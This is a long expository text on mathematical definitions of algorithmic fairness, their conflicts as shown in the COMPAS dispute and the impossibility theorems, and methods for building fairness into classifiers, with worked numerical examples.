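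Researchers have tried to make the similarity measure easier to obtain. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites proposals for a human arbiter, whose own sense of similarity then becomes the standard. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) aims for a weaker guarantee, since a sample of distances cannot guarantee fairness for every pair of people.

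Even with an agreed measure, a hostile lender can satisfy the condition. In an example adapted from Dwork and colleagues, a lender has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The measure sorts everyone by credit into two clusters. The distance is 0 between people in the same cluster and 1 between people in different clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90 minority customers and 90 others. The lender sends the high-credit cluster a good offer and the low-credit cluster an insulting message meant to drive them away. People in the same cluster are treated identically, so the condition holds, but the lender drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

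Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest such gap possible is the "Earthmover distance" between the two groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. In this example it is 0.8, the same as the gap between 90% and 10%. Individual fairness therefore guarantees demographic parity only if the measure places the two groups close together.

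### Counterfactual fairness

Hardt and colleagues show that the numbers in a table like the one above aren't enough to determine whether a tool discriminates. They construct two situations. In one, the best predictor of repayment combines a person's financial record with a fact such as the language spoken at home, which helps only because it stands in for race. In the other, repayment depends on wealth, wealth differs by race, and the best predictor is wealth alone. The first predictor looks like racial profiling and the second much less so. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution in both situations, which means any test that uses only those three facts gives the same result for both. Distinguishing the two situations also requires a claim about what causes what.

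Kusner and colleagues build such a claim into their definition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, and had everything that her group caused changed accordingly:

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

X is the rest of her file, and D(b) is the decision the tool would have made if her protected attribute had been b.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for one race and 0 for another, U is aggressiveness, and only U causes accidents. A driver has A = 1 and X = 3.

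- From these facts, infer that U = 2.
- Change A to 0 and leave U as it is.
- Recalculate X, which falls to 2.

A premium that rises with X would have been lower if she had belonged to the other race, so it is unfair. A premium based on X − A depends only on U and would have stayed the same. The insurer therefore has to use race in the formula to cancel its influence, and deleting race from the file would make the premium unfair.

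Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model as well as data on A, X and Y, according to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). The model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus an equation for each variable. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that the definition refers to the true causal model of the world, but developers can only fit an approximation. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations are in general unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same observations even if researchers could experiment on every variable.

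The main example in "Counterfactual Fairness" shows how much the predictions depend on the assumed causal graph. The paper uses a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades without bias by race or sex. It treats the entrance test, earlier grades and first-year grades as all affected by both attributes, so it can't use any of them directly. Instead, it assumes that a hidden quality, "knowledge", influences all three and does not depend on race or sex. Predicting from an estimate of knowledge raises the typical error from 0.873, with all the information, to 0.929.

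Someone else could draw a causal graph with arrows from race to schooling and from schooling to knowledge. The prediction then couldn't be based directly on knowledge. Kusner and colleagues find that ordinary prediction methods treat students unfairly by race, but their test assumes that their own graph is correct, so the result can't support the graph.

Read literally, the definition permits some blatant discrimination. It lets a tool use anything that the protected attribute doesn't cause. A defendant's race doesn't cause her mother's race, so a court could flag people by their mothers' race and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this case and say the problem is the list of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race. That is a sensible repair, but someone then has to get the list right as well as the causal graph.

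Researchers also dispute how much the definition adds. One paper argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) is a reply. The two overlap when the tool relies only on background factors such as U and these are spread equally across groups, because it will then flag every group at the same rate. But a tool can flag every group at the same rate without being counterfactually fair, for example if it favors half of a group because of race and penalizes the other half for the same reason.

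### Fairness across overlapping subgroups

The definitions that compare groups also depend on the choice of groups. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population divided equally by race and by gender, and a rule that flags all Black men and all white women and nobody else. The rule satisfies demographic parity for both attributes because it flags half of each race and half of each gender, even though it flags every Black man and no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

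Checking every conceivable group is no solution. Any tool that makes mistakes is unfair to the group that consists of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that fairly simple rules can describe in terms of protected attributes, such as every combination of race, sex and religion. For each such group g, they require

(share of the population in g) × |overall flagging rate − flagging rate in g| ≤ γ

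where γ is a small limit that someone chooses. A version for false positives counts only people without the outcome. The court tool flags 35% of all defendants and 50% of Group A, which is half the population, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

Now suppose the tool flags all 20 members of a small religious community. The left side is 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065. This is below a limit of 0.01, so the test misses the community, even though it catches the smaller gap between the two large groups. Kearns and colleagues need some allowance of this kind because a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate, but it leaves the smallest minorities with the least protection.

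The test requires detailed records of protected attributes, which many institutions don't keep. It also requires a lot of searching, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated group is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts the tool's decisions from protected attributes better than chance, because such a rule picks out a group that the tool treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no fast method always succeeds at this, but ordinary machine learning methods often do. Kearns and colleagues used them to train a classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes. The problem also arises outside invented examples. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods frequently satisfy the condition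 for each attribute separately while leaving substantial gaps where attributes intersect.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues strengthen calibration in a similar way and call the result multicalibration. For every group in a large collection, the average true probability of the outcome among members with a given score must lie within a small margin of that score, apart from a small share of exceptions. The collection includes any group that is large enough and that a computation of limited complexity can pick out from the file, whether or not protected attributes define it. This rules out scoring everyone in Group A at 50% when the file shows which members have never been in trouble before and police rarely arrest those members.

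Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and it sometimes fits moral intuition better than equal error rates do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. The testing company should not understate Ashkenazi customers' risk to equalize false alarm rates, or give them all the same estimate when their other data distinguishes them.

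Multicalibration protects only groups that can be identified from the recorded data. If a court records only defendants' race, a computation can distinguish groups only by race. The tool that scores all of Group A at 50% and all of Group B at 20% is then multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not address unfair or inadequate data.

The moral choice in Kearns and colleagues' definition is which attributes to list and how large to make γ, and a legislature could at least debate both. In multicalibration, the moral choice is what the institution records, how large a group must be to be covered, and how complex a computation the developer allows. These look like engineering settings, so a developer may choose them without noticing that they determine who gets protection.

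### Applying the definitions to language models

Recent work that covers text-generating systems still uses group definitions. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) expresses demographic parity, equal error rates and equalized odds in a common form by assigning a penalty to each bad result, averaging the penalty within each group, and comparing the averages. Because the penalty can be any nonnegative quantity, two of the paper's three main theorems also apply to generative tasks.

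The translation is not exact for equalized odds. It averages the cost of a missed case over the whole group, whereas a false negative rate counts only people who have the outcome. In each group in the invented city, the tool misses 40% of the people whom police later arrest. Those missed people make up 20% of everyone in Group A and 8% of everyone in Group B, so the cost version shows a gap even though the false negative rates are equal.

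Than also compares groups by ratio. If a chatbot insults four in 10,000 users from one group and one in 10,000 from another, the ratio is 4, the same as for the court tool's false positive rates of 40% and 10%. The difference is only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 30 for the court tool. Than uses ratios rather than differences because differences can hide disproportionate harm when harm is rare, but one of the theorems includes a floor so that negligible harms don't produce large ratios.

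A language model that accepts or rejects job applications makes the same kind of decision as the court tool, so every definition applies to it. A model that writes reference letters produces no decision D, so someone must first score each letter, perhaps for its warmth or length, and the choice of score determines what counts as unequal treatment. There is usually no outcome Y either, because no later event shows whether a letter was right, and without Y, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration cannot be computed. Individual fairness would require a measure of distance between any two requests. Demographic parity needs no outcome, but identical answers are not always fair, because good advice about Tay-Sachs, for example, should depend on a patient's ancestry.

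One practical test is to change the name in a request to one that suggests a different race and compare the answers. The test is close to counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues discuss the same experiment with names on job applications and interpret it as changing only perceived race. A résumé with a new name still lists the same school, address and previous jobs, all of which race may have influenced. A model can therefore give the same answer for both names and still violate counterfactual fairness.

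## Why the definitions conflict: the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems

In the invented city, the court tool's flags were right equally often in both groups, but it flagged harmless people in Group A four times as often as harmless people in Group B. In 2016 reporters found a similar pattern in a real court score. In the argument that followed, each side relied on a different definition of fairness. By the end of the year, several researchers had proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both definitions, because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

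### ProPublica's analysis

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a product of Northpointe, which has since renamed itself Equivant. Most defendants booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new offense. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

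For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They counted someone as having recidivated if a new offense, other than a traffic ticket or missed court date, led to a jail booking within two years. They found matching errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases.

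To compare errors by race, the reporters used 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two full years of records. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated every score above "low" as a flag, because the company's own guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. The counts, and the rates that follow from them, were:

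| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

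COMPAS rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend above low risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated 48% of white defendants as low risk but only 28% of Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to score above low risk than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same later behavior.

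An earlier study had found the same pattern in a different risk score. The reporters took their method from this 2006 study, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army looked at 532 men in a work-release program. The score had wrongly classified 42.7% of African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias outright. It argued mainly that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. The small difference meant that flags slightly overstated the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants.

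Northpointe also claimed "accuracy equity", and ProPublica's data support that too. When two defendants of the same race were compared, COMPAS had given the higher risk score to the one who reoffended first about 62% of the time, for both white and Black defendants. Northpointe's own study cites a rule of thumb that accuracy is satisfactory at 70% or above, so COMPAS was below that standard for both groups.

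Some of the dispute was about method. Northpointe objected that one of ProPublica's accuracy figures came from a sample that included people with less than two years of records. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the statistical model behind that figure accounts for the length of each person's record. Other critics thought people should be flagged only at a higher score.

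A more serious flaw came to light later. Among people scored near the end of the period, the reporters had kept everyone who reoffended but dropped those who had not reoffended and had less than two years of follow-up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders make flags look more reliable than they were, so the predictive values in the table are too high. The false positive rates hardly change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates also stay about the same. The error therefore does little to weaken ProPublica's main finding. Correcting it lowers the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but that alone does not show they were unequal.

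### How both sides could be right

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sets of figures fit together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags N × p × TPR people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR people. The number of wrong flags for each right one is therefore

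[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

The positive predictive value gives the same ratio in another form. If 60% of flags are right, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones, which is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This relation follows arithmetically from the four cells of the table, so it holds for any tool, whatever its developers intended. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, p / (1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ.

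In the invented city, police rearrest half of Group A and a fifth of Group B, so p / (1 − p) is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B. With a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 60% in both groups, the false positive rate is 1 × 2/3 × 60% = 40% in Group A and 0.25 × 2/3 × 60% = 10% in Group B.

Suppose the city council orders the court to lower Group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping 60% of the group's flags correct. By the identity, Group A's true positive rate must then fall from 60% to 15%. The tool would flag 125 people in Group A instead of 500, and 75 of the 125 flags would be correct. It would miss 425 of the group's 500 reoffenders, while still catching 60% of reoffenders in Group B.

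The court also can't raise Group B's false positive rate to Group A's 40% at the same PPV, because the tool would have to catch 240% of Group B's reoffenders. It could instead give up predictive parity and match Group A's error rates by flagging 320 harmless people in Group B rather than 80, but then only 27% of Group B's flags would be right. A better tool doesn't remove the conflict either. If it caught 60% of Group A's reoffenders and flagged only 10% of the group's harmless people, both error rates would match Group B's, but 86% of Group A's flags would be right, compared with 60% of Group B's.

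Some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable, but its size and direction depended on where someone set the threshold. The identity therefore doesn't imply, as people sometimes conclude, that the gap ProPublica reported was mathematically inevitable. If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, Broward County's base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders. A threshold that gave Black defendants a false positive rate of 23%, with the same predictive value as before, would have flagged about 38% of Black reoffenders.

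Chouldechova also showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. If sentencing guidelines gave everyone with a low score the minimum penalty and everyone with a high score the maximum, two groups of people who would not reoffend would receive different penalties on average. The difference would equal the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. A score that satisfies predictive parity can therefore still put a heavier burden on people in one group who would not reoffend. If a high score brings help instead, as Chouldechova notes of a score that federal probation officers use, the same gap in false positive rates means that more of those people get help.

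### The general theorem

COMPAS produces scores, and judges see more than a yes or no. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved a version of the conflict that covers scores directly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match the actual rates in each group.
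- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend equalized odds from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

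The invented city can illustrate the proof. Each person's score is a number of points between 0 and 1. If 100 people in one group each get 0.3 points, they have 30 points in total, and calibration means that police rearrest 30 of them. The points in a group therefore add up to the number of its members whom police rearrest, which is 500 in Group A and 200 in Group B.

Suppose reoffenders must also have the same average score in both groups, say 0.6. In Group A, the 500 reoffenders account for 300 points, which leaves 200 points for 500 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.4. In Group B, the 200 reoffenders account for 120 points, which leaves 80 points for 800 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.1. These averages differ, so balance for the negative class fails. A more accurate score narrows the gap. If reoffenders average 0.9, non-reoffenders average 0.1 in Group A and 0.025 in Group B. The gap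 disappears only with perfect prediction, when reoffenders get every point and non-reoffenders get none. If the groups had equal base rates, their non-reoffenders would have the same average score even without perfect prediction.

The second exception, equal base rates, guarantees little. A court can then meet all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score, but that score would not help it tell defendants apart. A more informative score may still fail one or more of the conditions.

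The exceptions are slightly wider for yes-or-no flags. A tool that never flags someone who would not reoffend has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, and it can miss the same share of reoffenders in each group. Calibration excludes this case because it also applies to the people the tool does not flag.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that demographic parity conflicts with calibration for the same reason. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores.

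Institutions can still combine some of the conditions. A court that gives up calibration can always achieve equalized odds. A court that insists on calibration can sometimes equalize one of the two error rates, but Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, prove that doing so is no better than randomizing a share of an existing tool's predictions. For example, suppose calibrated scores average 60% among Group A's reoffenders and 55% among Group B's. The court could pick half of Group A, or 500 people, at random and give each of them a score of 50%, the group's base rate. The averages would then match and the scores would stay calibrated, but only because the court ignored what it knew about those 500 people.

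The theorem covers any way of assigning risk estimates, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to a system of human decision-makers, so it gives courts no reason to go back to relying on judges alone. It also doesn't settle the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. Kleinberg and colleagues say they aim only to establish that the trade-offs exist, not to recommend how to resolve such conflicts.

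### How much inequality is acceptable

The theorems concern exact equality, which no real court achieves or needs, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. The closer the score comes to meeting the conditions, the closer the situation must be to one of those exceptions. So no score can get arbitrarily close to full equality in a city like the invented one. But the general result doesn't give the size of the gap that a particular court would have to accept.

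Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners may be satisfied with a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, depending on the use, and ask which combinations of error rates fit within that tolerance. One of their motivating cases is a model that predicts student performance where the high school graduation rate is roughly 10% lower for Black and Brown students than for white students.

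A moderate tolerance can make a large difference. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants with base rates of 30% and 20%:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 180 of 300 | 120 of 200 | |
| Harmless people flagged | 120 of 700 | 98 of 800 | |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 12.3% | 4.9 points |
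| Positive predictive value | 60% | 55% | 5.0 points |

A court that tolerates differences of 5 points could accept this tool under both equalized odds and predictive parity. Bell and colleagues report that many such models exist when base rates differ moderately, and found examples in experiments on five real datasets. The experiments matter because the arithmetic shows only which combinations are possible, and a developer's data may not be good enough to achieve them.

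If a court cares about equal accuracy rather than equal predictive value, the conflict is milder still. Accuracy is

TPR × p + (1 − FPR) × (1 − p)

When two groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, the gap in accuracy between them is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. With a base-rate gap of 10 points, a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, accuracy differs by only 3 points. A developer can calculate this gap before building anything.

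These results do not contradict the approximate theorem, because a 10-point difference in base rates counts as "nearly equal" if the tolerance is 5 points. They also don't show that COMPAS was approximately fair. In ProPublica's table, the false positive rates differ by 21 points and the false negative rates by 20, about twice the widest tolerance that Bell and colleagues mention.

Bell and colleagues also found that fair models can be easier to find when resources are scarce, for instance when a program has only a few places to fill. A court should be cautious about this finding, because part of the reason may be that flagging fewer people lowers both groups' false positive rates, which shrinks the gap between them. Suppose the invented city's tool flags only 75 people in Group A and 30 in Group B, with 60% of flags right and 9% of reoffenders caught in both. The false positive rates are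 6% and 1.5%. The gap of 4.5 points is within tolerance, yet someone who would not reoffend is still four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. As long as the share of flags that are right and the share of reoffenders caught are each equal across the groups, the base rates fix that ratio at four however few people the tool flags, so the disparity would still violate a limit on the ratio.

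### Limits that apply to a single definition

Than argues in "No-Free-Fairness", a preprint from June 2026, that disparities can persist even if a court responds to the conflict by choosing one comparison and ignoring the rest. Than's theorems concern a rule's average cost in each group, so the conflict they describe is between equality and performance, not between definitions of fairness.

One theorem applies when some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. Suppose the best possible rule a court could use makes mistakes about 30% of a minority that forms a fifth of the population and about 10% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 14%. No rule can do better than 30% for the minority, so equal error rates require at least 30% for everyone. The court would make more than twice as many mistakes overall, without making fewer about the minority. The proof is simple, and the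 result is close to a fact about averages. It doesn't show that equal error rates always require many more mistakes. If the minority's error rate is high because the court collected poor information about that group, better records could lower the rate and change the size of the trade-off.

Another theorem concerns tasks in which a perfect rule exists but the developer has to learn it from a limited number of examples. For any learning method, there is some such task in which the expected ratio of losses outside the group to losses inside it is at least one quarter. This bound allows equal losses, which have a ratio of 1, so it doesn't support Than's conclusion that clean data cannot guarantee fairness. For example, a rule that tosses a coin for everyone is wrong half the time in both groups and is consistent with the theorem. Small groups are plausibly harder to learn about because they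 supply fewer examples, but the bound doesn't establish that they must end up with worse predictions. It is also a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about the tasks that developers usually face.

The remaining theorem is about models that are too simple. If past arrests predict new ones strongly in one neighborhood and weakly in another, a formula that gives them the same weight everywhere will fit at least one neighborhood badly, even with more data. This limit comes from the model rather than the task, so a developer can often fix it by choosing a more flexible model.

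### Whether fairness requires the conflicting criteria

The impossibility theorems are troubling only if fairness requires the criteria that conflict. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require most of them. He imagines people in two rooms, each person holding a coin correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads. A tool predicts heads for every coin whose label is above 50%. Hedden considers the tool plainly fair because it uses the best information anyone could have, ignores the rooms, and applies one rule to everybody.

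Invented numbers show what happens to the criteria. Each room holds 100 people, and the coins land in exactly the expected proportions.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 40 at 80%, 60 at 30% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 40% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 64% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

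The tool fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal and no impossibility theorem applies. It satisfies only calibration, because the labels are accurate in both rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorems show that a fair tool will often have unequal error rates, and those unequal rates are no reason to call the tool itself unfair.

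Hedden's coin example is persuasive partly because nobody cares which room a person sits in, but people do care which race receives most of the false flags. A defender of equalized odds can argue that fairness between races depends partly on how unavoidable mistakes are distributed. The example also assumes that the coins' labels are correct, whereas a court has only records, and a higher false positive rate may be the first sign that those records are worse for one group. Someone can therefore accept Hedden's argument and still measure error rates, treating a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness.

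Calibration, the criterion he does not reject, gives little reassurance by itself, because a tool that scores everyone by race alone can be calibrated. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, adds that machine learning models typically meet conditions of this kind by default, so a vendor that reports meeting one may have done nothing to make its product fair.

Equal rates don't guarantee fair decisions either. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering their cases. The judge treats every group the same but still wrongs people who had a right to a proper hearing.

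Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the conflict. They want developers to keep all the incompatible measures, because each reflects a moral view that some people hold, and dropping one excludes that view from the evaluation. They compare this with political neutrality, which John Rawls also divided into several senses that nobody can fully satisfy together. Reporting all the measures would have let readers of the COMPAS dispute see both sides' figures in one place. But Broward County would still have had to decide where to set the threshold, and any threshold favors some measures over others.

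### What the theorems hold fixed

The proofs take the base rates and the consequences of a flag as given and show the limits of what a score can do about fairness. Fazelpour and Lipton think this explains why people misread the results as proof that fairness is impossible. A court controls only its own predictions, while the outcomes and the facts in each file depend on schools, employers, police and many others. The theorems therefore show that one decision-maker cannot end every disparity through its predictions alone.

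Green bases a program of reform on a similar point. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness", because it judges a decision by what is true of people at the moment of decision. A college that applies the same grade and test score standards to all applicants is fair in this sense, even if racial inequality in schooling produced the differences in scores. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also considers the social hierarchy around the decision. It leads to reforms that reduce the inequalities that feed into a decision and reforms that limit the harm to people whom the decision goes against.

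Both reforms change something the mathematics held constant. If better schools, jobs or housing lowered Group A's rearrest rate from 50% to 30%, its false positive rate would fall from 40% to 17%, even if the flags stayed just as reliable and caught the same share of reoffenders. Fairer policing could also lower the recorded rate, since it counts arrests rather than crimes. Reducing harm lowers the penalty in Chouldechova's formula. If a flag added one month rather than 12, harmless Black defendants would face about six extra days on average at Broward County's error rates, instead of two and a half months.

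Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. It means a county need not treat the choice between two definitions as its only decision, and it gives the county good reason to ask whether it should jail people because of a score. But the mathematical result still holds wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Some decisions also leave limited room to reduce the harm, because a lender with a fixed budget must turn someone away. Changes in schooling or policing take years, and a judge who uses a score in the meantime will still have to accept unequal error rates or unequal predictive values.

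## Building a definition into a system, and what follows

Once an institution has chosen a fairness definition, a developer has to make the system meet it. The developer can alter the data before training, build the definition into training, or adjust the decisions of a finished predictor. Each method can close a gap between groups, but the methods differ in when the developer needs to know a person's group and in who is made worse off.

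### Repairing the data

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the American legal idea of "disparate impact", which covers selection rules that look neutral but favor one group in practice. The paper tests whether a program can predict a person's group from the facts in their file. If no program can guess applicants' sex from their files much better than chance, no program that relies on those files can select men and women at very different rates.

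When the files reveal the group, the developer repairs them by replacing each value with the one at the same rank in a compromise distribution. If there are two groups, that distribution lies halfway between theirs. In an invented example from the paper, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals anything about sex. A developer can also move the values part of the way. A half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

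The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of a classifier's success rates on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, a full repair by sex lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

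The method handles only values that a developer can put in order. It also repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns may still reveal the group. And because it ranks people against their own group, it resembles race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991.

### Adding penalties during training

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns training into a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor adds penalties for violating the fairness condition and increases them where the violation is worst. The learner then retrains to minimize mistakes and penalties together. They repeat this until neither could gain much by changing its strategy.

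Take demographic parity in the invented city, where the court tool flags half of Group A and a fifth of Group B. Suppose a mistake costs 1 point, and the auditor adds 0.2 points for each flag in Group A and subtracts 0.2 for each flag in Group B. If q is a person's chance of rearrest, the expected costs are:

| | Flag | Don't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1 − q) + 0.2 | q |
| Group B | (1 − q) − 0.2 | q |

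Flagging has the lower expected loss only when q is above 60% in Group A and above 40% in Group B. Without the penalties, the threshold would be 50% in both. Even if the tool isn't given a person's group, the penalties change how much weight it gives to facts that are more common in one group.

The method needs the protected attribute during training but not when the tool makes decisions. It works for demographic parity and equalized odds, but not for calibration or predictive parity, because those two conditions concern people grouped by the tool's own output. According to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), the original version handles yes-or-no decisions and typically one fairness definition at a time.

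Agarwal and colleagues tested it on four datasets alongside other methods. Almost all the methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Errors rose most, in relative terms, on Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation and the protected attribute was gender. One method, which gives some records more weight, often left substantial disparities.

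The game produces a collection of classifiers, and the institution picks one at random for each case. That may not work for loans. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that applicants could apply several times and get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a way to find a single fixed classifier, but the method is practical only when there are few groups.

### Adjusting a finished predictor

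Hardt and colleagues adjust the tool's decisions without changing its training. Their method uses only the tool's output and the person's group, and it changes some decisions at random. Setting the proportions of decisions to change requires past outcomes for each group.

Suppose the court wants equalized odds, and so wants Group B to have the same rates as Group A: 60% true positives and 40% false positives. The tool currently flags 60% of Group B's reoffenders and 10% of its harmless members. Let k be the share of Group B's flags that the court keeps, and r the share of its unflagged members whom the court flags at random. Then

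0.6k + 0.4r = 0.6 (true positive rate)

0.1k + 0.9r = 0.4 (false positive rate)

The solution is k = 76% and r = 36%, so the court cancels 48 of Group B's 200 flags and flags 288 of the 800 people the tool had cleared. On average, it still flags 120 of the group's reoffenders, but it now flags 320 people who would not reoffend instead of 80. Nothing changes for Group A.

Other pairs of rates would also satisfy equalized odds, and the pair the method produces depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It produces this pair if a missed reoffender counts as between about 1.2 and 2.8 times as bad as a wrong flag. If the two mistakes count equally, flagging nobody is best, because it produces 700 mistakes rather than 800.

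A court that has scores as well as flags can choose from more combinations of error rates, but under equalized odds its performance is still limited by the group whose outcomes the scores predict worst. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve, because the court can do it with a separate cutoff for each group, without randomizing.

### Levelling down

In that example, the gap in false positive rates falls from 30 points to zero, but the only visible effect is that the court flags 240 more harmless people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off.

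Mittelstadt and colleagues trace levelling down to what researchers measure. If researchers measure fairness only as the gap between groups, making the better-off group worse off counts as much as helping the worse-off group. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" because few researchers set out to defend equality regardless of the harm it causes. The field's presumed aim was to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also find that the field does not measure or report what it would need to justify levelling down.

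Hardt and colleagues see in equalized odds an incentive to improve predictions, which is a partial defense. They also recommend adjusting a finished predictor only when better information is no longer an option. The incentive is stronger for a bank than for a court, because a bank loses money when it lends to the wrong people, whereas most of the harm from a court's flagging the wrong people falls on those people.

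Mittelstadt and colleagues propose judging systems by the harm they do to people. A simple rule of this kind would cap the false positive rate at, say, 15% in every group. Flagging more harmless people in Group B could never help a court meet that rule.

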